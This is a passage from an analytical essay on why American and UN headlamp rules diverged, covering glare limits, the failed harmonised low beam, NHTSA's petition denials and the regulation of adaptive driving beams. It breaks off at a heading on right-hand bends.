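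That does not clear the lamp makers. A company that had invested in sealed-beam factories had good reason to want the rule to stay. The Sixth Circuit's account of the 1973 decision does not mention any request to exclude foreign lamps, but a judgment would be unlikely to record private lobbying. The lamp makers' own papers and the minutes of the SAE lighting committee would be more likely to show it. On the evidence here, the rule put foreign carmakers at a disadvantage, but there is no good reason to think officials intended this.

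NHTSA's safety argument weakened over time. The agency had good reason to want spare parts that every shop could stock, but this did not require every lamp to have the same shape. European regulators had standardised bulbs instead, and NHTSA did much the same in 1983, though it could probably have done so years earlier.

### Roads, glare and inertia

The rules might also have differed because road conditions differed. NHTSA attributes the differences between countries' beams to specific road and driving conditions. Mortimer notes in *Headlamp Performance Factors Affecting the Visibility of Older Drivers in Night Driving* that the American low beam faded more gradually, which put more light on roadsides and overhead signs. This could explain some of the difference in beams, although NHTSA did not add minimum levels for lighting signs until 1993.

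Roads cannot explain why only the United States required sealed lamps of a fixed size. Canada has similar roads, but its 1971 standard did not require sealed beams. Citroën had sold the DS in Canada with full European lighting since 1968. The company went back to American lamps there in mid-1971, apparently to standardise its cars across Canada and the United States.

Different attitudes to glare explain more of the divergence. Mortimer writes that Europeans had always tried to minimise glare for oncoming drivers. European lamps used a small shield to keep the filament's light off the lower part of the reflector, which gave the beam its sharp cutoff. The American low beam caused more glare, but tests generally found only small differences in how well drivers could see, so neither side had a strong safety reason to switch.

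For high beams, though, the United States was stricter, and it justified its limit by citing glare. In its *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1996), NHTSA refused a request from the German supplier Bosch to raise the limit from 75,000 to 140,000 candela. Bosch wanted to sell one headlamp in both markets without compromising on brightness. NHTSA answered that one lamp could already meet both rules. Once converted to the American test voltage, the European range was 37,800 to 189,000 candela, so a lamp of 40,000 to 75,000 would pass in both places, though it would not be as bright as some customers might like.

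NHTSA also worried about when drivers would dim their high beams. Most states required drivers to dim them 500 feet from an oncoming car, a distance that dated from the time of the 37,500-candela limit. Because light weakens with the square of the distance, the dimming distance d has to grow with the square root of the lamp's intensity I to keep glare the same:

d₂ = d₁ × √(I₂ / I₁)

This gives about 700 feet for 75,000 candela and about 970 feet for 140,000. Because the states had not changed their laws after the 1978 increase, and NHTSA could not make them, the old dimming distance had become a reason to keep the newer intensity limit.

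The same decision is the best evidence for inertia. The 1978 limit rested on research showing that light above 150,000 candela per car increased glare and helped drivers see only marginally better. Eighteen years later, NHTSA admitted that it had done no similar research since. SAE had calculated that drivers at 65 miles an hour needed at least 243,000 candela to spot a dark obstacle in time to stop, but this did not persuade NHTSA, because SAE had not studied glare. NHTSA also conceded that many drivers in the emptier parts of the country could probably benefit from brighter high beams, but it kept the limit because Bosch had offered no safety research.

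A rule can last a long time under this burden of proof without anyone trying to protect an industry. Bosch had to show that a limit of 140,000 candela was better, while nobody had to show that the existing limit of 75,000 was still right. Inertia also fits the history of the lamp itself. Rectangular lamps and halogen bulbs both reached ordinary American cars roughly 15 years after European ones, and several of the main changes followed a petition from an American carmaker. Four decades after the sealed beam went on sale, *History of Automotive Lighting in Europe* (Maurer, 1980) called for harmonisation and described it as only just getting under way.

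## The attempt to agree on one worldwide low beam

American headlamp rules mostly changed one petition at a time, and each change left the American and European beams separate. In the 1990s, lighting experts from the United States, Europe and Japan tried to develop a single low beam that regulators everywhere could adopt. They took eight years to agree on a draft, which neither the UN forum nor the United States adopted.

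### Eight years to a draft

GRE, the UN working party on lighting, had been discussing a better low beam since 1984, and in August 1990 it asked the expert group GTB to propose one. GTB's *Harmonized Passing Beam (Dipped-Beam) Pattern* (2001) recounts that the group set up a Coordinating Committee of people from industry, standards bodies and research in the three regions. The committee began with a bibliography of 94 papers and a University of Michigan study. The four test points proposed in that study became the core of the new beam.

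The main motive for a common low beam was economic. *Recent steps toward international harmonization of the low-beam headlamp pattern* (Sivak and Flannagan, 1994) argued that because neither existing beam was better overall, there was a strong economic reason to have only one. SAE, the American engineering society, published its own version of a common beam in January 1995. In November 1998, the GTB committee met in South Africa and reached what Sivak and colleagues called "apparent agreement" on the low beam. In July 1999, GTB sent GRE a 13-page justification, *Rationale of harmonized passing (dipped) beam pattern*.

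GTB called the work "difficult and controversial". The committee had to reconcile the limits, the test procedures, the checks on mass-produced lamps and the habits of each industry. Agreeing on a number was not enough, because the same number can be stricter in one system than in another. A later version of the UN draft, for instance, limited light towards oncoming drivers to 320 candela but let a production lamp exceed this by 125 candela. NHTSA allows no such margin, though it does allow the lamp to be re-aimed slightly.

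Governments at GRE accepted that they would all have to make concessions. In return, they wanted a guarantee that the beam would be good, would not compromise safety and would be accepted worldwide. The last condition made the deal fragile, because if one important government refused the beam, the others would no longer have a reason to make concessions.

Germany objected in October 2000 because its experts wanted lower glare limits at some test points and across a zone above the cutoff. GTB replied that its values were the best available compromise and that any change would seriously endanger harmonisation as a whole. It did not dispute that people, especially older drivers, complained about glare. But nobody seemed to have studied the complaints systematically, and no research connected glare with accident data. The lack of evidence helped GTB answer Germany but later made it harder to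 persuade NHTSA.

### What each side would give up

GTB changed the beam, and in January 2004 it submitted *Proposal for Draft Amendments to Regulation No. 112* (2004), which would have added the common beam to the main UN headlamp regulation of the time as a new "Class C". The two existing classes would have stayed, so manufacturers could have ignored the new one.

| Part of the beam | GTB's 2004 draft (candela) | Where the limit came from |
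|---|---|---|
| Right edge of the road, 0.6° down | At least 10,000 | Raised from 7,500, partly to match American practice |
| Oncoming drivers, 0.5° up and 1.5° left | At most 320 | One of the four common test points |
| Zone above the cutoff, left side | At most 440 | Existing European limit |
| Zone above the cutoff, right side | At most 625 | Raised to allow more light along the kerb |
| Overhead signs, 2° up | At least 135 at each of three points | Same figure as the American minimum |
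| Overhead signs, 4° up | At least 64 at each of three points | Same figure as the American minimum |

American manufacturers who chose this beam would have had to cut glare sharply. 320 candela is equivalent to about 395 at the American test voltage, and the median American lamp in the Michigan sample produced 779. European manufacturers would have needed at least a quarter more light at the road edge than their median lamp produced. They would also have had to light overhead signs, although the small position lamps could help. The draft kept the European idea of a cutoff sharp enough to aim by.

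GRE discussed the draft that spring. According to UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Lighting and Light-Signalling* (2004), many delegations welcomed it. Japan proposed further amendments, and Germany wanted a specification for the voltage at which lamps operate on the road, again to prevent glare. GRE put off the decision until its next session.

### The petition to NHTSA

On 21 July 2004 GTB and SAE's lighting committee petitioned NHTSA to allow the common low beam as an option alongside existing American lamps. They also asked for a common high beam, which GTB had proposed to GRE in *Rationale of harmonized driving beam (main-beam) pattern* (2001). Its intensity limit was 140,000 candela, which NHTSA had refused Bosch in 1996.

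The petitioners argued that drivers would face less glare, because the most relevant limit would fall from 1,000 candela to 500. (The 500 candela limit is looser than the one in GTB's UN draft, even after correcting for voltage, so the two versions may not have matched exactly.) They also promised better light on signs, wider high beams and possibly cheaper lamps. Manufacturers would save on design, testing and tooling by selling one lamp in several markets, and would stock fewer versions.

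While NHTSA considered this, GRE discussed the beam again in April 2005. UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Lighting and Light-Signalling* (2005) records a disagreement about which treaty to use. Japan and Canada wanted to amend the UN regulations first, under the 1958 agreement. Italy, supported by Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, preferred a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs.

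The 1958 agreement was the stronger route. Its parties could have adopted Class C without American consent, by the two-thirds majority required at the time. Countries applying the regulation would have had to accept one another's Class C lamps. A global technical regulation would have needed a unanimous vote and left every country free not to adopt it. Italy's preference for a global regulation makes sense if the aim was to include the Americans. It also meant that European governments would not have to admit the new lamps in the meantime.

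GRE praised GTB's "huge work" and called the draft a perfect basis for a global regulation, but postponed the matter until it knew NHTSA's decision, a country had offered to sponsor the regulation, and the committee that runs the 1998 agreement had consented. GTB suggested going ahead with only the common beam's provisions on the cutoff. Its *Proposal for draft amendments to Regulation no. 112* (2006) covered the definition and sharpness of the cutoff.

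### Why NHTSA refused

NHTSA took five years to reply. It denied the petition in August 2009, in the Federal Register notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108* (2009). Some of its reasons were much better than others.

Its main worry about the low beam was aim. The American standard required at least 15,000 candela at a point 1.5 degrees down, and the petitioners wanted to replace this with at least 10,000 candela at 0.6 degrees down. An SAE inspection code allows a headlamp to be misaligned by up to 0.76 degrees. If a lamp points that much too high, the light meant for the old test point lands 0.74 degrees below the horizontal, but the light meant for the new one lands 0.16 degrees above it, near the height of other drivers' eyes. The petitioners had not addressed this.

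The geometry is right, but it does not show that the new beam would have been worse than the old one. The American limits published in 1995 already required at least 10,000 candela about half a degree down on the right, so an ordinary American lamp could cause the same trouble when aimed too high. But those limits also capped that point at 20,000 candela, while the proposed point had no maximum. Without the 15,000-candela requirement, a designer could also have moved the brightest part of the beam further up. Tests of misaimed lamps of both kinds would have helped settle the question, but neither NHTSA nor the petitioners offered any.

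NHTSA also doubted that the extra sign lighting would do measurable good, because it thought many headlamps already met the three additional minimums. It also objected that the proposal counted light from the parking lamps, which could have allowed a headlamp that put less light on signs than before. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, since drivers normally have both lamps on at night and signs receive light from both. But NHTSA had good reason to expect only a small improvement.

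The high-beam limit was the easiest part of the petition to reject. The petitioners relied on a Michigan report that had tested intensities between 75,000 and 140,000 candela, but not 140,000. They expected drivers to see only 5 to 10 per cent further with an 87 per cent higher limit. If visibility depended only on how light spreads with distance, the gain would be about 37 per cent, so most of the extra light would bring little benefit. The petitioners had not estimated the safety benefit or whether extra glare would cancel it out. Because they had bundled this limit with the low beam, the agency had another reason to refuse the whole petition.

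NHTSA's best technical point was about the bulbs used in testing. An American headlamp must pass with any legal bulb of the right type, so the manufacturer has to allow for bulbs that are slightly dim or misshapen. The petitioners wanted to test with specially accurate bulbs, as UN laboratories do. But if a lamp gives exactly 10,000 candela with an accurate bulb, it will give only 9,000 when a driver fits a legal bulb that is 10 per cent dimmer. The driver then has less light than the standard appears to guarantee. The petitioners had no evidence that this would not happen. They could have avoided the problem by asking for the new test points and keeping the American rule on bulbs.

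NHTSA complained that the petitioners had not estimated the savings for manufacturers or consumers. The petitioners should have had some figures, since headlamp makers know what tooling costs. But the beam was optional, and a manufacturer would have used it only if it expected to gain, so NHTSA did not need an exact figure to conclude that some companies would save money. It was fair to ask whether those companies would pass the savings on to car buyers, which the petitioners had not settled.

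### Who had to prove what

NHTSA wanted data showing that the common beam's safety benefits would be comparable to those of the existing one, or that companies could save money without making the roads less safe. Even that is difficult to show for a headlamp. American crash data could not help, because nobody could sell the lamp in the United States. Japan had put some of the low-beam test points into its national rules, so it may have had some relevant experience, but not with the complete beam. Even for lamps already on the road, GTB had conceded in 2001 that no research linked glare to accidents.

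The petitioners could still have tested prototype lamps on the road to find out how far drivers could see, how much glare the lamps caused and what happened when the lamps pointed too high. The results would have been only indirect evidence about crashes, but much better than none. The petitioners also had a clear hint from NHTSA's 1998 policy on foreign standards that the agency would expect a comparison of safety benefits.

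NHTSA rejected the new beam for lack of evidence but did not apply the same test to its existing limits, which it kept despite suspecting that they were out of date. In the Federal Register notice of the denial, it conceded that most of the American low-beam limits had barely changed in several decades and were designed for sealed beams. In those lamps, the light at a few test points had been a good guide to the light between them. Modern optics can produce very different patterns between the same points, and NHTSA thought it might be worth limiting whole zones, as the petitioners proposed. It promised a wider review of the standard that would consider harmonisation, but warned that this would take some time.

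NHTSA also remarked that the UN had still not approved the common beam, although the petitioners had expected approval in autumn 2004. GRE, meanwhile, had been waiting to hear from NHTSA, and SAE had been waiting even longer for the UN. SAE International's *Harmonized Vehicle Headlamp Performance Requirements* (2006) describes the American version of the beam as "dormant" since 1995, pending matching UN amendments. SAE eventually updated it without them. In February 2011, after the denial, SAE reissued *Harmonized Vehicle Headlamp Performance Requirements* (2011) as "stabilized", its label for a document it no longer expects to revise regularly.

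The experts had settled most of the technical questions, but GTB and SAE could only submit drafts to regulators, who had no duty to adopt a common beam and no deadline for deciding. Governments also had little to lose by waiting, because cars already had legal headlamps, and any official who approved the new beam would share the blame if people complained about glare. Manufacturers would have gained from a common rule, but they could get part of the benefit without one by designing a lamp that met both existing sets of limits.

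After the refusal, the discussion moved to newer technology. Driving Vision News (2019) reports that NHTSA, SAE and GTB were discussing in 2012 what it would take to bring new kinds of lighting into the American rules.

### A global rule for installing lamps

GRE had a second harmonisation project that was supposed to be easier. In January 2003 Canada proposed a global technical regulation on how lamps are installed, covering their colour, their position, the angles from which they are visible and how they switch on. It would not have changed the beam. In UNECE's *Proposal to Develop a Global Technical Regulation* (2003), Canada argued that unfamiliar lights confuse people who drive abroad, and that common lamp positions would let a carmaker press one set of body panels for every market. Canada also wanted this regulation to take precedence over any other global rule on lighting, because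 a lamp's position affects how bright it needs to be.

Work on the common beam therefore had to wait. When GRE discussed a global regulation for the beam in April 2005, the American expert wanted the installation rule finished first to avoid diverting resources.

By then the installation rule was late. In spring 2004 its chairman had hoped to send a final text to the 1998 agreement's executive committee in November 2005, but a later progress report gave the date as March 2006 (UNECE, 2004). The rule was held up because countries had different requirements that the group considered equally safe, and in several cases no country would give way. The group cut the choices to two and kept both in the text as options, hoping to remove the options once the regulation was in place. The Netherlands objected that this was a poor way to harmonize the rules.

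The executive committee dealt with the problem in November 2005 by narrowing the rule. UNECE's *Report of WP.29 on Its One-Hundred-and-Thirty-Seventh Session* (2005) records that the committee asked for every paragraph about the colour of lamps and about which lamps a vehicle must have to be deleted, so that each country could decide those matters for itself. This made agreement easier, but it removed much of what Canada had wanted for travelling drivers. For example, a rear turn signal may be red in the United States but must be amber under UN rules, and the narrower text would have kept that difference.

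At the same meeting, the parties voted unanimously to list FMVSS 108 as a candidate for a future global regulation. The listing did not oblige anyone to accept American lamps or to start drafting. GRE also appealed for countries to sponsor new lighting rules. The agreement could produce global regulations, since its parties had already established one on door locks.

GRE planned to look at another draft of the installation rule in April 2006, but the project then seems to have lapsed without a formal vote. GTB tried to revive the general idea in June 2012 with a proposal to WP.29, the forum above GRE. It explained the proposal that October in *Global Harmonisation of Automotive Lighting Regulations* (2012). This attempt did not produce a global lighting regulation either.

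### Still waiting for sponsors

GRE has no global regulation to negotiate unless a government sponsors one, which means taking responsibility for the proposal and supporting the work on it. GRE's agenda for October 2019 described the group as "awaiting new proposals and sponsors" (reproduced in *1998 Agreement*, 2019, on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules). Members had recently discussed whether a global regulation might come from their work on simplifying the UN lighting rules or from the signals that automated vehicles will need.

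UNECE's (2025) agenda for GRE's first session that year used the same words, as did the agenda for October 2025 on GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Lighting and Light-signalling* page. The item has become a formality. UNECE reports that nobody had any information to share under it at GRE's ninety-first session.

GRE has instead been working mainly on merging the UN's many lighting regulations and making them less dependent on particular technologies. According to UNECE's *Status of pending GRE proposals*, the group in charge of this work hoped simpler rules would encourage global regulations or persuade more countries to join the 1958 agreement. The work was still going on when GRE met in April 2026, according to a progress report on GlobalAutoRegs. GRE also heard about ways for car lighting to save energy.

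GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a status report dated 13 November 2026 lists five working parties with global technical regulations in progress or under amendment, on subjects such as automated driving and electric vehicle safety. GRE is the only one of WP.29's six working parties not on the list.

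## Partial measures that narrowed the gap

While GTB and SAE were negotiating a common low beam in the 1990s, NHTSA made two smaller changes to FMVSS 108 that reduced the differences between American and UN lamps. Each took about two years and gave manufacturers a new option without removing any existing ones.

### A cutoff that mechanics could see

The 1997 change began with a problem in how American garages aimed headlamps. After 1983, lamps came in so many shapes that garages needed more and more adapters for their mechanical aiming devices. Many aimed lamps by eye instead, although the American beam had no clear line to aim by. NHTSA believed that a growing number of cars had badly aimed headlamps, which meant more glare for other drivers and less light on the road.

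NHTSA dealt with this through negotiated rulemaking, in which the groups affected by a rule work out its contents before the agency proposes it. Fifteen organisations joined NHTSA on the committee, including GTB, a Japanese standards body, the European parts makers, American carmakers, state officials, a consumer group and a company that made aiming equipment. Federal mediators ran the meetings. The committee first met in July 1995 and agreed on a text in May 1996. Everyone who commented on the proposal supported it, and NHTSA adopted it in March 1997.

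The rule allows manufacturers to sell a lamp that mechanics aim by eye if its low beam has a cutoff. Laboratories find the cutoff with the same formula that the UN regulation now uses, and both rules set the minimum sharpness at 0.13. The committee took that minimum from SAE's draft of the common beam and the measuring procedure from GTB. The common-beam experts had also worked on three of the new test points. The common-beam project failed as a whole, but NHTSA put parts of it into American law.

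| Part of the beam | Older American limit (candela) | 1997 option (candela) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 0.5° down | At most 3,000 | No limit |
| Left, 0.86° down | No limit | 1,800 to 12,000 |
| Straight ahead, 0.86° down | No limit | At least 4,500 |
| Right edge of the road | 10,000 to 20,000, at 0.5° down | At least 10,000, at 0.6° down |

For lamps with the new beam, NHTSA removed the 3,000-candela limit on the left, which had been the hardest to reconcile with the UN rule. Its new range at the lower spot easily includes the current UN minimum of 5,000 candela.

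But the committee had also decided that the basic characteristics of the American beam must not change. It chose to create the cutoff by brightening the area below the line instead of dimming the area above it. An American lamp could therefore have a European-looking edge and still send up to 1,000 candela towards oncoming drivers. This probably made agreement much easier, because nobody had to give up light on overhead signs, but the biggest difference between the two beams remained.

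The American cutoff can also be higher. If it is on the left, the laboratory sets it 0.4 degrees below the horizontal, compared with 0.57 degrees under the UN regulation. With a lamp 75 centimetres above the ground, the American cutoff meets the road about 107 metres ahead and the UN cutoff 75 metres. American designers may also put the cutoff on the right, while a UN lamp always has the flat part on the side of oncoming traffic.

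Suppliers complained most about sideways aim. European lamps had screws for adjusting the beam sideways as well as up and down. NHTSA required lamps aimed by eye either to be fixed sideways or to carry a built-in gauge, because the American beam had no visible feature to show a mechanic whether it pointed too far left or right. The French supplier Valeo objected that this would force companies to keep making separate lamps for each market. Two German suppliers, Bosch and Hella, wanted to use a kink in the cutoff as the sideways marker, but NHTSA answered that no such marker was well enough developed yet. It added that manufacturers now thought one beam might satisfy both markets, and estimated that Valeo would save about $10 million per design, far more than the gauge would cost. NHTSA did not show how it arrived at that figure, and a beam for both markets was still only a possibility. Still,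 Valeo was now objecting to a gauge, which is a much smaller obstacle than a different beam.

When NHTSA refused the common beam in 2009, it objected to relying on a test point of 10,000 candela at 0.6 degrees down. It had already adopted that test point in its 1997 rule, though alongside its requirement for brighter light closer to the car. That makes the refusal look a little less consistent.

The committee had several advantages over the common-beam project. NHTSA took part, so a deal among the members was very likely to become law. Nobody had to show that a foreign beam was as safe as the American one, since the case for the rule rested on badly aimed lamps in the United States. The new beam was also optional. Wagner, an American lamp maker, wanted NHTSA to make it compulsory after three years, but Volvo objected and the American carmakers wanted to see results from the road first.

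Negotiation itself should not get too much of the credit. Mobility Engineering's *WCX* reports that NHTSA is open to using the method again on some safety issues, and lists conditions for doing so, including a reasonable likelihood that the committee will reach consensus within a fixed time. An agency that follows this test will mostly negotiate rules that people were already close to agreeing on.

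### The UN option for concealed headlamps

Some cars used to have headlamps that were hidden behind a cover, or folded into the bodywork, until the driver switched them on. In August 1999 NHTSA let manufacturers of these cars follow the UN requirements for the concealing mechanism instead of the US ones.

The two texts were nearly identical. Both required a single switch to light the lamps and open the cover fully within three seconds, at any temperature from −30 to +50 °C. Both also required the cover to stay open if the power failed while the lamps were on.

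NHTSA found one difference that could affect safety. The American text, unlike the UN text, required that mechanics be able to aim the lamp without taking apart the concealing mechanism, whose parts might get in the way of a mechanical aimer. NHTSA therefore limited the UN option to lamps that did not need an external aimer, meaning those with a built-in gauge or with the cutoff NHTSA had introduced two years earlier.

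The proposal drew no public comments, and NHTSA did not expect the UN option to be cheaper to meet. The rule can't have changed many lamps, but it shows why a regulator might dislike even a harmless option. NHTSA had found that a company whose product failed a test under one option might claim that it met another, forcing the agency to test it again. The 1999 rule makes each manufacturer choose an option irrevocably before it certifies the vehicle.

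### Six requests for equivalence

The concealed-headlamp rule was one result of a larger request. In August 1997 two carmakers' associations petitioned NHTSA to accept European rules as functionally equivalent to five American standards. According to The Auto Channel's *World's Automakers Ask NHTSA to Harmonize 5 Safety Standards* (1997), they hoped this would be a first step towards functionally equivalent standards worldwide. Together with an insurers' research institute, they made a sixth request about side-impact crashes. NHTSA told the carmakers that the five petitions contained too little data, and in May 1998 it published its procedure for judging equivalence.

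| Subject | NHTSA's decision |
|---|---|
| Windscreen defrosting | Refused in 1999 |
| Windscreen wiping | Refused in 1999 |
| Concealed headlamps | Accepted in 1999 |
| Side impact | Mostly refused in 2000 |
| Head restraints | Accepted in 2004, for a few years only |
| Seat belts | Outcome unclear |

At a public meeting, NHTSA had used the windscreen rules as examples of foreign standards that seemed to require essentially the same performance as its own. The US and foreign rules both required wipers and defrosters to clear similar percentages of certain zones of the glass, but they defined the zones differently. The petitioners called the differences insignificant.

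NHTSA asked the petitioners to compare the European and American windscreen zones by overlaying them on a Cadillac, a Ford and a Chrysler. The European zones were smaller on all three. The critical area in front of the driver averaged 81 per cent of the American one, and the larger zone covering most of the windscreen averaged 88 per cent. The petitioners had no evidence about how this affected drivers' vision, so NHTSA presumed that less cleared glass meant less safety and refused both requests. The presumption is sensible, but the overlays compared only the legal minimums, so they did not show that European cars cleared less glass or that the difference caused any crashes.

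NHTSA's final procedure partly addressed Chrysler's objection, because it allows the agency to compare measured performance when a standard is meant to prevent crashes. The comparison worked for windscreens because a larger cleared area has no obvious drawback, unlike a brighter low beam.

For side impacts, NHTSA ran the European test on eight vehicles that manufacturers had certified to the American standard. NHTSA's *Regulatory, Research and Technological Developments* reports that the European test ranked the vehicles differently and that the European crash dummy's ribs did not move properly. The agency also thought the barrier that struck the car was too light and soft to represent American traffic. It could not conclude that the two standards were equivalent, so it refused most of the petition. But the European dummy could measure more kinds of injury than the American one, so NHTSA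 agreed to consider adopting it once engineers had fixed the ribs. American and European researchers then worked on an improved version that both sides could use, although they had not agreed on the crash test or the pass mark.

Among important subjects, head restraints came closest to a success. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Head Restraints* (2004) found UN Regulation 17 equivalent to the existing American standard, but it also replaced that standard with a stricter one, which required taller front head restraints and limited the gap behind the occupant's head. NHTSA expected the new standard to prevent almost 17,000 whiplash injuries a year. Manufacturers could use the UN regulation only until the new standard became compulsory. NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions* gives that date as September 2009, a year later than first planned.

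So only the concealed-headlamp option came without an end date, and the two texts already agreed on it. The procedure is better at confirming that two rules match than at bringing different rules together. Under it, NHTSA also gives low priority to petitions like these, because it would rather spend its time raising American standards to the level of better foreign ones. The procedure, set out in NHTSA's *Appendix B to Part 553*, was still in the federal code in April 2026. But all six requests date from 1997, so they are weak evidence of how the agency would treat a well-documented petition today.

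### Canada and Australia accept UN lamps

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Collective amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 98, 112, 113 and 123* (2018), Canada amended its lighting standard to allow UN headlamps as well as American-type ones. It did so without waiting for a common beam or for the United States. A carmaker can now sell whichever type of lamp it already makes in Canada. Canada has more to gain from this than the United States does, because a company might not find it worthwhile to design a lamp for the Canadian market alone.

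A country that accepts another body's rules also depends on how that body maintains them. The Canadian standard refers to UN Regulations by number. In 2018 GRE, a forum of other governments, was preparing to freeze those regulations and replace them with a single new one, which would have left the Canadian standard referring to obsolete texts. An expert from SAE proposed adding references to the new regulation in the old ones. GRE agreed that October, which allowed Canada to keep its arrangement.

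Both kinds of lamp are therefore legal in Canada, on roads that resemble those in the United States. Canadian crash records could in principle provide some of the evidence that regulators have lacked, although glare would still be hard to reconstruct after a crash.

Australia copies the UN text into its own law. The Australian Government signed its version of Regulation 149 on 11 June 2026. This version keeps the technical requirements but exempts manufacturers from the UN provisions on approvals, factory checks and approval marks, and it refers to Australian bulb regulations instead of UN ones. Australia therefore has the same beam requirements as Europe but checks compliance through its own system.

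A copy can go out of date. The Australian text includes UN amendments only up to September 2024, more than a year and a half before the minister signed it, and officials will have to revise it whenever they want to add later ones.

American companies have an interest in which rules such countries choose. In a submission to the Australian government, the American Automotive Policy Council argued that many carmakers find the American standards and certification system harder to satisfy than the UN one. Even if this is true, it gives an importing country little reason to prefer American lamps, since a standard can be hard to meet without making roads safer.

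### Are newer subjects easier?

Outside lighting, governments have slowly agreed on common rules under the 1998 agreement. They had 20 global technical regulations in 2019. The European Commission's proposal for the June 2026 session of WP.29 refers to global regulation No. 21 and supports a new one on automated driving. It also lists changes to 97 UN Regulations but to only two global regulations, on pedestrian safety and hydrogen vehicles. These counts exaggerate the difference in activity because many of the 97 changes only adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles.

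The head-restraint standard shows that a global rule can follow national law. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Head Restraints* (2007) revised the 2004 standard after petitions from manufacturers and others, and it also describes work on a global regulation for the same equipment. NHTSA had therefore settled most of its own requirements before there was a global text to adopt.

The United States has also used foreign work when writing a new standard. DOT, NHTSA's parent department, reported in its 2022 account of standards work that NHTSA had written a new standard on how well large buses withstand a rollover. NHTSA based it on UN Regulation 66, which it considered the most suitable test available after comparing it with a different federal rollover test that had applied to school buses since 1977.

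Governments have made a more ambitious attempt at early agreement on automated driving, drafting a rule under each treaty. The Commission describes the global technical regulation as a set of high-level requirements with a harmonised method for checking that the systems are safe. That should be easier to agree on than a table of candela limits, but it leaves each country more room to judge for itself whether a particular car is safe.

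These cases suggest that newer subjects converge more easily, though they are too few to establish this. They are also not a fair sample, because carmakers chose the older subjects when they petitioned in 1997, while NHTSA itself decided to borrow the bus test. NHTSA's policy also favours new subjects. Its *Appendix C to Part 553* makes continuous improvement in safety the agency's main goal under the 1998 agreement, particularly through new global regulations that take account of "current and anticipated technology".

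Conflicts between existing national rules probably matter more than the age of the technology. Concealed headlamps were an old subject, and the American and UN rules for them matched almost word for word. Adaptive headlamps were new, but regulators still had to fit them into existing limits on glare, and the two sets of rules diverged again.

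## Adaptive headlamps and a second divergence

An adaptive driving beam keeps high-beam light on the road and dims only the parts that would dazzle other people. This largely avoids the trade-off between visibility and glare that American and European regulators had disagreed about, so they might have been able to adopt a single rule for the new technology. The UN regulations have allowed adaptive beams since 2006. NHTSA allowed them in 2022, but with a test that most existing systems cannot pass.

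### How the beam adapts

A camera detects the headlamps and taillamps of other vehicles, typically up to about 25 degrees to each side. The system then dims the part of the beam that points at each vehicle, either with a moving shade or by switching off individual LEDs. The dim patch follows the vehicle, and the full light returns once it has gone. The driver has a high beam on an empty road and only a low beam in heavy traffic. Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, uses 35 LEDs in each headlamp, according to Axios' *Rivian's smart headlights outshine in the U.S* (2026).

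Many American cars already switched between high and low beams automatically, but they switched the whole beam, so the driver lost all of the extra light for a single oncoming car. An adaptive beam dims only the part around that car. This could make a big difference, because most drivers use their high beams too little, according to research cited by NHTSA.

If an adaptive headlamp's camera misses an oncoming car, the other driver gets the full high beam, which cannot happen with an ordinary low beam. A laboratory test of the lamp alone would not reveal this failure, so regulators also had to test the whole car.

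### Nine years from petition to rule

In March 2013, Toyota asked NHTSA to allow adaptive beams. Carmakers were unsure whether FMVSS 108 already permitted them, and NHTSA had never formally answered the question. Under self-certification, a company could not settle it by submitting its system for approval.

Volkswagen in 2016 and BMW in 2017 asked NHTSA for temporary exemptions to sell cars with adaptive beams. The agency did not decide either request until February 2022, when it refused both. Even a few exempt cars could have shown how well European systems worked on American roads.

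NHTSA proposed a rule on adaptive headlamps in October 2018, and in 2021 Congress gave it two years to finish the rule. The 2021 law defined an adaptive headlamp as one that meets J3069, a test SAE published in 2016. On a plain reading, any lamp that passed SAE's test would become legal. NHTSA argued that it could add its own requirements as long as one lamp could satisfy both those and SAE's test. It said that vehicle safety law still applied. It also said that it had already called SAE's test inadequate in 2018, so Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to overrule the agency. NHTSA's reading is defensible, but it makes the law's definition nearly pointless, because a lamp can meet the definition and still be illegal.

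The rule took effect on 22 February 2022. Twelve organisations petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it, including carmakers, lamp suppliers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. NHTSA took almost three years to reply, and denied all twelve petitions on 30 December 2024 in a Federal Register notice (2024).

### Three ways to test for glare

Under the UN regulations, an approval engineer rides in the car on city streets, multi-lane roads and country roads, and judges whether the beam dazzles anyone. NHTSA rejected this test as too subjective but based some of its own test situations on it.

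In SAE's test, the car drives along a straight track past fixtures that carry simulated vehicle lamps and light meters. The light reaching an oncoming driver must not exceed 1.8 lux at 30 metres, 0.7 at 60 metres, or 0.3 at 120 and 155 metres. If the adaptive system exceeds a limit, the testers repeat the run with the car's ordinary low beam. The system still passes if it gave at most 25 per cent more light than the low beam.

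NHTSA had tested European systems in 2015, and its research influenced both its own test and SAE's. The two tests therefore have similar glare limits but differ in most other ways.

| | UN approval | SAE J3069 | FMVSS 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Public roads | Straight track | Straight and curved track |
| Other vehicles | Real traffic | Fixtures with simulated lamps | Fixtures with lamps from real vehicle models |
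| Measure of glare | Engineer's judgement | Light meters, with limits at four distances | Light meters, with limits from 15 to 220 metres |
| Tolerance | Engineer's judgement | 25 per cent above the car's own low beam | 0.1 seconds above the limit |
| Bright part of the beam, in the laboratory | Higher maximum than in the US | At least the low-beam minimums | Full US high-beam limits |

SAE's test simulates bends on a straight track by placing the fixtures to the side and switching their lamps on suddenly. NHTSA thought that only real bends would show how a system behaves on the road. It also wanted real lamps, because SAE's simulated taillamp emits 7 candela while a legal one may emit only 2, so a system could pass SAE's test and still fail to detect a car with dim taillamps.

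NHTSA kept its laboratory limits because the track test measures only glare. Without a minimum for how much light the driver gets, a system could pass the track test by dimming far too much of the road.

The agency made some concessions to the industry. Its 2018 proposal would have used actual vehicles in its tests, chosen from almost any model of the previous five years. After manufacturers objected, NHTSA switched to fixtures with lamps from a Toyota Camry, a Ford F-150 pickup and a Harley-Davidson motorcycle. Toyota and the carmakers' alliance then asked for the option of using actual vehicles, because newer systems recognise more of a vehicle than its lamps. NHTSA refused because not every vehicle has the other features, such as grilles.

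### Glare on right-hand bends

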